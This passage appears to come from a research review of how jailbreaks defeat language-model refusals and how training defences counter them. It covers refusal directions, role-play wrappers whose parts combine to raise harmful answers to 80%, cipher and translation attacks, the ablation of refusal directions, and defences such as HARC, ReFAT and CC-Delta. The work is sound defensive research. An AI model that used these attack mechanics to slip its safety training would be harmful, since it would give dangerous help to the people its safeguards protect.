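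With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. Attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, and the same happened with two other pairs of models. Gibberish suffixes optimized against the student also transferred better after the training.

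They argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training, and they recommend external classifiers as a defence. The experiment supports the idea that representations play a role, but it doesn't rule out safety training. During a talk by Angell (2026), a listener pointed out that refusal training can completely change what a model refuses while barely changing its representations. Angell agreed that one could construct counterexamples to the link between similarity and transfer.

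The same talk described a case where resistance, rather than vulnerability, spread from one model to another. A well-known persona attack worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, the attack became much weaker on Qwen too. Angell cautioned against generalizing from one attack, but the result does suggest that ordinary training can change a model's response to a wrapper even when the data contain no wrappers.

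Angell, Brinkmann and He's revised paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that persona attacks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do. The researchers suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. Ciphers may also transfer less often because some models can't decode them, as happened when GPT-3.5 received requests in Base64, whereas almost any chat model can follow a persona prompt.

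### Two meanings of transfer

In this research, "transfer" can mean that the same attack prompt works on two models, or that training a model against one disguise also protects it against another. Angell and colleagues studied transfer between models, but a developer deciding whether to train on wrappers needs to know whether protection transfers between disguises.

Different attacks can transfer between models without exploiting the same flaw, and they can exploit the same flaw in one model without transferring to another. Suppose that two models share two separate flaws, one exploited by persona prompts and the other by fictional frames. Both attacks would transfer perfectly between the models, but training against persona prompts would not stop fictional frames. Now suppose that each model has a single flaw, which every attack on it exploits, but that the two models have different flaws.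 Attacks tailored to one model would fail on the other, but fixing the flaw in either model would stop every attack on that model.

Transfer between models can still help a developer decide what to test. A persona prompt that works on a similar model is a good candidate for the training data, but a cipher that fails on a small open model may still work on a more capable one. Chang and colleagues found that even models with the same training data can have different weak points, so developers need to test attacks found on other models against their own.

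Patterns of transfer between models also give indirect evidence about mechanisms. If personas and ciphers exploited exactly the same weakness, we would expect them to transfer between roughly the same models, apart from differences in the ability to decode. They don't, which is some reason to doubt that training on personas would protect against ciphers. Angell also said in the talk that some attacks probably work by different mechanisms from others. To separate mechanism from decoding ability, researchers could compare personas and ciphers only on models that reliably decode harmless requests in the same cipher.

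## How models represent harm and refusal when a request is wrapped

A model that writes a phishing email for a film script may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and complied anyway. Training needs to teach the model to recognize harmful requests inside stories in the first case, and to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful in the second. The output looks the same in both cases, so several groups have searched models' activations for separate signs of harm and refusal.

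### One direction that controls refusal

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token it reads. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it, so the list at a given layer combines the outputs of all earlier layers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these lists for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

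$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{harmful}} \mathbf{x}(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{harmless}} \mathbf{x}(p)$$

Here **x**(*p*) is the residual stream for prompt *p* at one layer and one token. The researchers used the marker tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. The difference of means gave one candidate direction for each layer and marker, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

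To remove the direction, they took out the part of every activation that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. They tried this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refusals fell sharply once the direction was gone. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous.

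The result doesn't show what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so harm and refusal were correlated in the data. Some of the harmful instructions came from AdvBench, which repeats incriminating phrases, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, which contains ordinary tasks. The difference between the averages could therefore include harm, refusal and alarming vocabulary.

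It also doesn't show that the direction is the only one, because the method looks for one effective direction and would find one even if there were several. Results on Llama 2 7B already hinted that something else was involved. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction permanently by editing the weights, the model answered 79.9% of HarmBench requests harmfully without its default system message (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6% with it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* describes later work that found several independent directions that affect refusal. An attack could therefore weaken one route to refusal and leave another intact.

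### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to distinguish how it represents harm from how it represents refusal. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the two can be told apart only when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The activations for an answered harmful request should resemble those for other harmful requests if they group by harm, or those for other answered requests if they group by refusal.

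*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines two tokens, the last one in the user's request and the last one in the whole prompt, which also includes the markers that open the model's reply. The model has read the entire request by both points. But the paper reports that deleting these markers makes models refuse harmful requests much less often, so part of the refusal seems to form there.

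| Request | At the end of the request, it resembles | At the end of the prompt, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the first token grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second grouped by how the model responded. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second token might also represent harm, and that its activations might group by response because the model misjudged the harm in these cases.

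They therefore designed a test, the reply inversion task, in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite words. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmful request the correct reply is "Certainly", which normally begins a helpful answer. For a harmless one it is "No", which sounds like a refusal. They then added or subtracted a direction for harmfulness, computed at the end of the request, or added one for refusal, computed at the end of the prompt. The typical replies, according to Zhao and colleagues, were:

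| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer on the cake question to "Certainly", which a direction that only encouraged refusal would not have done. The refusal direction changed the answer on the bomb question to "No", although a stronger sense of harm should have reinforced "Certainly". The two directions therefore have different effects, and on Llama 2 they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1.

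Zhao and colleagues also take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. This is weaker evidence, because a direction that makes words like "No" more likely would produce the same answer regardless of that judgement.

Another reason for caution is that a direction labelled "harm" can pick up something much more trivial. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request in their 1-billion-parameter models. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the last token of the request explained how strongly prompts pointed in that direction. Of the harmful instructions they used to compute it, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction may have largely captured whether a request ended in a punctuation mark. However, punctuation alone would not easily explain the reversed replies in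 the inversion task.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks that used gibberish suffixes, persuasive rewrites or prompt templates. The refusal signal was weak across these attacks, but the harm signal remained strong for some of them. So in the paper's abstract, they write that "certain" jailbreak methods work by reducing refusal without reversing the model's belief about harm. In their slides, they describe this more broadly, as if it applied to jailbroken prompts in general.

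In a test on jailbroken models, a classifier based on Qwen2's own harm signal correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that had been rewritten persuasively, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. So a model may still represent the harm in many cases when a request is reworded. The classifier may have missed the other quarter because the rewording hid the harm from the model, or because it failed to detect harm that the model did represent.

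Chua and colleagues found that other attacks had different effects. A DAN template suppressed the model's representation of refusal but not of harmfulness, PAIR did the reverse, and CodeAttack suppressed both. The drop in perceived harm that Ball and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt may partly be a drop in refusal.

### What role-play changes

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* examines wrappers more closely by pairing each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. If a wrapper changes the activations for both requests in the same way, subtracting one set of activations from the other removes that change and leaves the difference due to content.

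Besides the academic and red-team wrappers, the researchers used a military intelligence briefing and a historical case study. Across four open models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without a wrapper, depending on the model and the collection of requests. With a wrapper, it was at most 10.4%.

They calculated the average harmful–harmless difference without a wrapper, **r**, and with one, **δ**. Their score measures how much of the original difference remains:

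$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain difference is (4, 0). If it becomes (3, 1) inside the wrapper, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If it becomes (0.4, 1), the score is 0.1. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because its axis is at right angles to the original difference.

The researchers computed one score over the tokens of the request, called harmfulness retention, and another over the markers just before the answer, called refusal transfer. They used only harmful requests that the model refused in plain form, and separated those that the wrapper got answered from those that the model still refused. These are averages over the last quarter of the layers, on AdvBench requests:

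| Model | At the request: refusal lost | At the request: refusal kept | Before the answer: refusal lost | Before the answer: refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | none kept | 0.07 | none kept |

The model's representations of harmful and harmless content differed strongly at the request, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The difference was much weaker just before the answer, especially when the model stopped refusing. The researchers call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation". HarmBench requests showed the same pattern, with somewhat higher scores.

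Some of the contrast between the two positions arises because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request can't change the activations at the request itself. A wrapper made up only of such instructions would leave the first score at exactly 1, regardless of how well the model recognized the harm. Only the persona and the opening of the scenario, which come before the request, could have lowered it.

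The low scores before the answer are also less surprising because a model's internal states for the harmful and harmless requests should be more similar when it is about to help with both than when it is about to refuse one. Most of the fall, from 1 to about 0.3, occurred even when the model still refused. The score fell further, to about 0.1, when the model stopped refusing.

Some groups of kept refusals were tiny, with only four requests for Llama under the academic wrapper. The researchers repeated the comparison using only wrappers that left at least 20 refusals, with the same reference difference for both groups. The gap between lost and kept refusals remained in all three models where they could measure it.

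The Llama and Qwen results also have a confound, because only the plain prompts included a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant. Gemma's chat format doesn't allow system messages, so both of its prompts lacked one. Gemma still showed the pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the answer. The system message therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though it could have changed the size of the scores for Llama and Qwen.

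The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where the red-team wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering barely helped, and it still gave harmful answers to about nine in ten wrapped AdvBench requests.

### Parts of a wrapper that work together

The researchers then split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task and output rules. They tested every combination, this time without varying the system message. The table gives average rates for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

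| Parts present | Answered harmfully | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

If each part added its own effect to the rate, all three together would produce about 36% harmful answers, not 80.2%. The gap doesn't necessarily contradict the toy rule, which adds up scores and then applies a threshold. Suppose a harmful request scores 3, the threshold is 1.5, and each part of a wrapper subtracts 0.8. One part lowers the score to 2.2, so the model still refuses, but a second lowers it to 1.4 and the model answers.

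A persona therefore looks almost harmless when tested alone, but it can do a lot of damage when combined with other parts of a wrapper. A developer who selects training examples by testing each part separately would miss most of the failures. The exact size of the combined effects is uncertain because the automatic judge marked about 16% of responses across the four models as unclear.

### Restoring refusal by editing activations

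So far, the scores show only a correlation between a weaker difference before the answer and a lost refusal. To test whether activations at that point can affect whether the model refuses, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* added back the missing part of the difference, **r** − **δ**, at the markers before the answer, without changing the wrapped prompt.

With the best settings, this repair restored Llama's refusals on 100% of the prompts under all four wrappers. It also worked nearly every time on Qwen3 under the red-team and historical wrappers, but raised refusals by only 0.2 percentage points under the military one. These figures are optimistic because the researchers built and tested each repair on the same requests and reported the best results from many layers and strengths.

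*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the first words of a harmful reply. Restoring the full activations brought refusal back to 100%, but so did a control that used benign activations, so the large edit had apparently just disrupted the attack. Adding the harm direction alone had some effect, beating random edits of the same size by 34 and 17 percentage points, but no strength or layer the researchers tried restored refusal selectively. The repair experiment compared edited responses with unedited ones, so some of its success could also come from disruption.

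In a second set of edits, the safety-relay researchers did use separate requests to build and test each direction. They started with prompts containing a scenario and a suffix but no persona, then shifted the activations towards their average value on prompts that lacked one of those two parts. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful answers to harmful requests, and the refusal rate on the matched harmless requests before and after the edit.

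| Model | Scenario edit: harmful answers | Scenario edit: harmless refused | Suffix edit: harmful answers | Suffix edit: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | 0.4% → 33.9% | −29.4 | 0.4% → 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | 1.2% → 88.6% | −33.1 | 1.2% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | 0.0% → 13.9% | −10.9 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | 0.0% → 0.3% | −35.0 | 0.0% → 6.9% |

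The scenario edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. It evidently made Gemma refuse almost everything. It did not repair a link between harm and refusal, because that would not have raised refusals of harmless requests. The suffix edit was more selective, particularly on Llama and Qwen3.

A smaller change to Llama seemed to work even better. The researchers ran the red-team prompt without its scenario, recorded the outputs of three attention heads in one layer, and inserted them into the run with the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

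But even before the edit, only 14.3% of the model's answers to those harmless requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the edit preserved useful role-play.

The researchers also tried to find out what these heads respond to. Llama refused every sampled harmful request when the scenario asked it to carry out an activity, but answered 53% to 81% of them harmfully when the scenario asked for an analysis instead. Moving the heads' outputs from the activity prompts to the analysis prompts reduced harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points. But swapping outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate, by as much as 25 points. The heads therefore affect whether Llama answers harmfully, but they don't cleanly represent the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing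 it.

### When the request is in another language

Translation is a different problem, because a model may recognize harm less reliably in some languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

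The refusal direction was much the same across languages. Removing the English direction made models comply far more often in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked across languages, and removing them brought compliance close to or above 90%. Adding a direction usually brought compliance close to zero. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%.

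The separation between harmful and harmless prompts inside the models varied more across languages. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when prompts lie close to their own group and far from the other. On Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. They conclude that refusal can fail in other languages because the two groups overlap, even though the refusal direction still works.

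The scores don't match the failure rates well, though. Yoruba scored 0.32 on Llama, higher than German, yet Llama answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The researchers say this is because the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

They also measured the separation at the layer and tokens where they found the refusal direction. They acknowledge that, under Zhao and colleagues' distinction, this comes after the model has identified harm. A weak separation there could mean that the model never detected the harm in Korean, or that it did but the information didn't reach the place they measured. Measuring the separation at the end of the request would help distinguish these two explanations.

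### What this means for refusal training

The evidence suggests that when models comply with harmful requests in legible wrappers, they often recognize the harm but don't refuse. A developer whose model writes phishing emails for film scripts might add more plain phishing requests to the training data. If the model already represents the harm inside the script, those examples mostly reinforce recognition that already works. In the toy rule, *h* is already 1, and the failure comes from a negative *b*, which plain requests don't constrain.

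Training on wrapped harmful examples, balanced with wrapped harmless ones, should address this more directly. That fits two sets of behavioural results. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models often helped with misconduct they could label as such, and Wang, Qin and colleagues reduced jailbreaks most when the model's answer had to follow from its own safety assessment.

Activation consistency training is close to a trained version of the repair, since it pulls the activations at the end of a wrapped prompt towards those of the plain one. It had a modest effect on Gemini's attack success rate, which suggests that an edit that works by hand may not work as well as a training method.

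This reasoning applies less well to thorough rewrites, ciphers and translations, where the model may not detect the harm. The range of harms covered in training also still matters. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, so a model might detect fraud inside a story but miss a less familiar kind of harm.

We can't tell from the directions which training data produced them. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of harm. That would make sense if the judgement came largely from pretraining and safety training mainly connected it to refusal. But the models had already been through both stages, so earlier safety training could have shaped the judgement too.

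Similar refusal directions don't guarantee similar robustness. When researchers fine-tuned three open base models on the same prompts, training on plain refusals and training on preferred and rejected answers produced similar refusal directions, while training on refusals with written reasoning produced a quite different one. But on Llama and Gemma, the models trained on preferences resisted role-play and similar wrappers about as well as those trained on refusals with reasoning, and the models trained on plain refusals were much more vulnerable.

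## Probes and training methods that use internal harm signals

If a model often represents a wrapped request as harmful and complies anyway, a developer could train it to refuse whenever that internal signal appears, without listing any wrappers. But the developer still has to choose the examples that define the signal. Bosco and Srinivasan first trained their harm detectors on plain prompts, and most of those detectors flagged harmless requests inside a jailbreak template. A model that relied on such a signal would refuse harmless requests from novelists, just like a model that had learned to distrust wrappers.

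### Harm signals in the prompt and in the answer

Chua and colleagues compared a method called HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling) with the SFT and DPO baselines described earlier. HARC builds on the finding that harm and refusal have separate directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are similar in the middle layers but nearly at right angles in the late ones, so a prompt can activate one without the other.

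DAN suppresses only the refusal signal, PAIR only the harm signal, and CodeAttack both. PAIR's rewrites push the harm signal below that of ordinary harmless prompts in nearly every layer, perhaps because the rewrites resemble educational questions. The contrast is weaker on Qwen-2.5-7B, where both signals stay moderate to high on DAN and PAIR prompts.

Chua and colleagues then looked for the same signals in the answer. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed two more directions:

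$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}(\text{harmful answers}) - \bar{h}(\text{harmless answers})$$

$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{h}(\text{refusals}) - \bar{h}(\text{harmful answers})$$

To obtain the harmful answers, they removed the model's refusal direction so that it complied.

The harm signal was strong in the answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, even though PAIR suppressed it in the prompt. In answers to CodeAttack prompts, the signal was moderate but still distinct from that in harmless answers. The researchers conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, even when it did not detect the harm in the request.

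The evidence for this is suggestive. The harm direction comes from comparing answers on dangerous topics with answers on ordinary ones, so it may partly reflect the topic. The researchers also measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, which doesn't show how long the signal lasts. The refusal signal was strong in these answers too, even though the model was complying. The researchers say this signal arrives too late to change the answer, but its strength might also mean that the refusal direction measures something other than refusal.

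### Training harm and refusal to appear together

HARC trains both signals to be strong on harmful prompts and absent on harmless ones. Let *p*harm be the cosine between the harm direction and the activations at the end of the request, and *p*refusal the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations just before the answer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

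$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has a harm cosine of 0.4 and a refusal cosine of −0.1. If the prompt is labeled "harmful", the loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and training raises both cosines, mainly the refusal cosine. If it is labeled "harmless", the loss is 0.4, and training lowers the harm cosine. The same loss is also applied to the answer, using the two directions computed there, which is meant for attacks that hide the harm until the model starts writing.

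HARC also trains on ordinary refusals and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. It recomputes the directions every 200 steps because training changes the activations.

This loss adds two separate penalties, and the label on each training prompt sets the direction of both. Despite the name, no term makes refusal depend on harm. HARC also trains on the same plain requests as the SFT baseline, so any protection against wrappers has to generalize from those requests.

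### What HARC gained, and where it failed

Much of it carried over. The average harmfulness score across the four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen. These scores are rescaled judge ratings, as in the SFT comparison, not shares of successful attacks. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 0.109 to 0.035 on Llama and from 0.091 to 0.026 on Qwen.

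An ablation separates the effect of the coupling loss from the effects of the refusals and the drift penalty. The harmfulness scores below are averages over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack.

| Training | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: XSTest refused | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.091 |
| Refusals and drift penalty | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
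| With coupling at the prompt | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| With coupling at the answer | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| With coupling at both | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Coupling roughly halved harmfulness scores compared with training on the same data without it, and in most versions it didn't add refusals. This is good evidence that the internal loss has an effect that ordinary refusal training does not. Coupling at both the prompt and the answer produced fewer needless refusals than coupling at the prompt alone, but it was no safer, and on Qwen it was less safe. The results therefore don't show that the model needs the signal in its answer to resist these attacks.

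HARC also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the average score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 0.048 to 0.065. Adding DPO afterwards lowered the average on the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.015 but raised it on the smaller Qwen from 0.133 to 0.260.

CodeAttack remained the hardest attack. HARC lowered its score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. According to Chua and colleagues, CodeAttack prompts are nearly at right angles to both directions, so they provide almost no training signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. A CodeAttack prompt labelled "harmful" should therefore have produced a strong correction, but the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts. HARC mostly strengthened the model's existing response to plain harmful requests,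 and a request hidden in code barely triggers that response.

The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC, and their reused PAIR prompts could not adapt to it. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, roughly as many as it took to undo SFT, compared with about 400 for Circuit Breakers.

The experiments also didn't include wrapped harmless requests. After training, DAN prompts with harmful requests moved into the region of activation space where plain harmful prompts lie. If harmless requests in the same template moved there too, the model would refuse them.

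### Simulating a wrapper inside the model

A wrapper can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. Instead of collecting wrappers, a developer can therefore change the activations directly during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) introduced one version of this idea for language models' harmful behaviour. Each training step searches for a small change δ to the activations *h* that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible relative to a safe one. It then updates the model's weights to reverse that preference:

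$$\min_{\text{weights}} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \Big[ \log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid h + \delta) - \log P(\text{safe answer} \mid h + \delta) \Big]$$

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the model could plausibly still answer the original request. Since the loss makes a specific harmful answer less likely, this method partly targets the answer, as Safe Unlearning does.

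*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with a fixed change. Its method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway, so the model has to rely on other evidence that the request is harmful. ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps. It needs about 50% more computation for reading each prompt, whereas latent adversarial training needs roughly ten times as many passes through the model.

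Yu and colleagues chose this change because four kinds of attack, including PAIR and human-written jailbreaks, shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the usual value along that direction, most of the attacks stopped working. They call this shift a universal mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Chua and colleagues that PAIR suppresses the harm signal and leaves the refusal signal active. Yu and colleagues computed a single direction at a single token, so it may mix the two signals.

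The training set contained 5,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three judges. "Plain refusals" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In the last column, the attacker removes the refusal direction directly, which is close to what ReFAT trains against.

| Model and training | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
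|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, released | 7.1% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama, plain refusals | 7.2% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama, latent adversarial training | 6.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama, ReFAT | 5.5% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, released | 72.9% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, plain refusals | 15.3% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| Mistral, ReFAT | 6.5% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
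| Gemma-7B, released | 26.2% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| Gemma, plain refusals | 9.9% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% |
| Gemma, ReFAT | 9.9% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

Both methods made GCG and PAIR less successful without training on any written attack. They helped much less against human-written wrappers. On Mistral, training on plain refusals had already cut the success of these wrappers from 72.9% to 15.3%, and on Gemma, ReFAT gave no further reduction. So simulated attacks helped mainly against GCG's gibberish suffixes and PAIR's rewrites, where training on plain refusals carried over poorly.

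Models trained with ReFAT needlessly refused XSTest questions about as often as models given ordinary refusal training, but the training data included 150 XSTest questions, and the researchers tested no wrapped benign requests.

Some of the GCG prompts that still worked against ReFAT made the model reply in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to compute the direction were too uniform, so the training covered only part of what an attack can change.

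Latent adversarial training has a similar problem because its search targets specific harmful answers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that these answers cover too little of the harmful behaviour seen in real jailbreaks, and proposes a search that doesn't need a target answer. It reports better robustness without excessive refusals of borderline requests.

### Undoing a wrapper's effect on single features

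Changing the activations can also help after training, while the model is answering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is a "feature", and researchers hope features correspond to distinct concepts more closely than the original activations do.

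Their method, CC-Delta, works in four steps:

1. Run each harmful request through the model with and without a wrapper, and record the features on the words of the request only.
2. Keep the features that the wrapper shifts consistently in one direction, and drop those that shift in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the template's style.
3. Rank the rest by how large and regular the shift is.
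4. When the model answers a new prompt, shift the top features back by the average amount, multiplied by a chosen strength.

For a given strength and number of features, the last step of CC-Delta amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations. It does this for every prompt, harmful or not, so it doesn't detect harm. CC-Delta is most similar to the jailbreak vectors of Ball and colleagues, but it is restricted to selected features.

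Assogba and colleagues selected the features using five wrapper attacks and tested them on new requests. They held out six rewriting attacks and a sixth wrapper, which presents the request as an entry in a list of labelled examples. On these unseen attacks, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better on all four models than a standard vector, which uses the average difference in all activations without selecting features. The transfer to rewriting attacks is notable because they don't contain the original request. It agrees with the finding by Ball's team that undoing one attack's effect can block others.

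The next table compares CC-Delta with two other defences across all twelve attacks. The first number in each cell is safety, where 100 means no harmful help, and the second is the score for following exact instructions. The reminder is a few sentences in the prompt telling the model to be responsible. For CC-Delta, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than ten points.

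| Model | Released | Reminder | Latent adversarial training | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 65.7 | 60.1 / 67.7 | 91.3 / 44.6 | 63.3 / 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.6 | 99.3 / 25.7 | 70.5 / 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.5 | 77.3 / 84.8 | 99.8 / 17.4 | 74.1 / 77.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 80.2 | 64.1 / 82.0 | 79.5 / 76.5 | 70.4 / 72.8 |

At this setting, CC-Delta's gains are modest. On Llama, the reminder made the model safer with no downside. Stronger settings of CC-Delta brought safety close to 100, but the models lost most of their ability to follow instructions.

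This later study also tests latent adversarial training, and the results vary widely between models. On Qwen, latent adversarial training made the model safer than CC-Delta did and damaged its abilities less. On Llama, it stopped nearly every attack, but the trained model could hardly follow instructions and often wrote poorly when asked harmful questions. The two defences used different training data, and other settings might have damaged Llama less.

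Across the models, safety and instruction-following tended to move in opposite directions, much as Qwen3-4B became worse at following instructions after consistency training.

PAIR was harder to stop than the fixed attacks. On Llama, safety against PAIR rose from 17.3 to 32.0 when no measure of usefulness could fall by more than 10 points, and to 66.7 when the limit was 25 points. On Gemma-2-9B, safety rose only from 19.4 to 34.1 with the 25-point limit.

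It isn't clear that the selected features have much to do with harm. The top feature on Llama responds to text about legal limits on speech, but others respond to musicians, drinks or web links. All of the top 25 became weaker inside a wrapper, and 19 of them disappeared. Assogba and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks often suppress features of the original request. But their pairs contain only harmful requests, so some features might just mark a request at the start of a prompt. Putting harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether the features react to harm.

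### How well a probe can read harm inside a wrapper

Comparisons of that kind need matched requests, which Wu and Wei (2026) built on a very large scale in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from public collections in everyday language and give each one a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible. For example, a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home has a twin about stage money.

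They then put both twins inside the same wrapper. The 261 wrappers consist of 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings. A probe that reacted only to the wrapper would give both twins the same score, so it would do no better than chance. The developer still chooses between request and wrapper, but does so when building the pairs.

Controlling for vocabulary also matters. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases separated the labels fairly well or perfectly, so a probe trained on such data might detect little besides alarming words.

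Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled prompts. Their main probe reads every layer and scores each token. Its error *E* is the chance that it ranks a random harmless prompt as more harmful than a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

With plenty of labels, the error settles at a floor that falls with the number of parameters *N*, in billions:

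$$E(N) = A \, N^{-\alpha}$$

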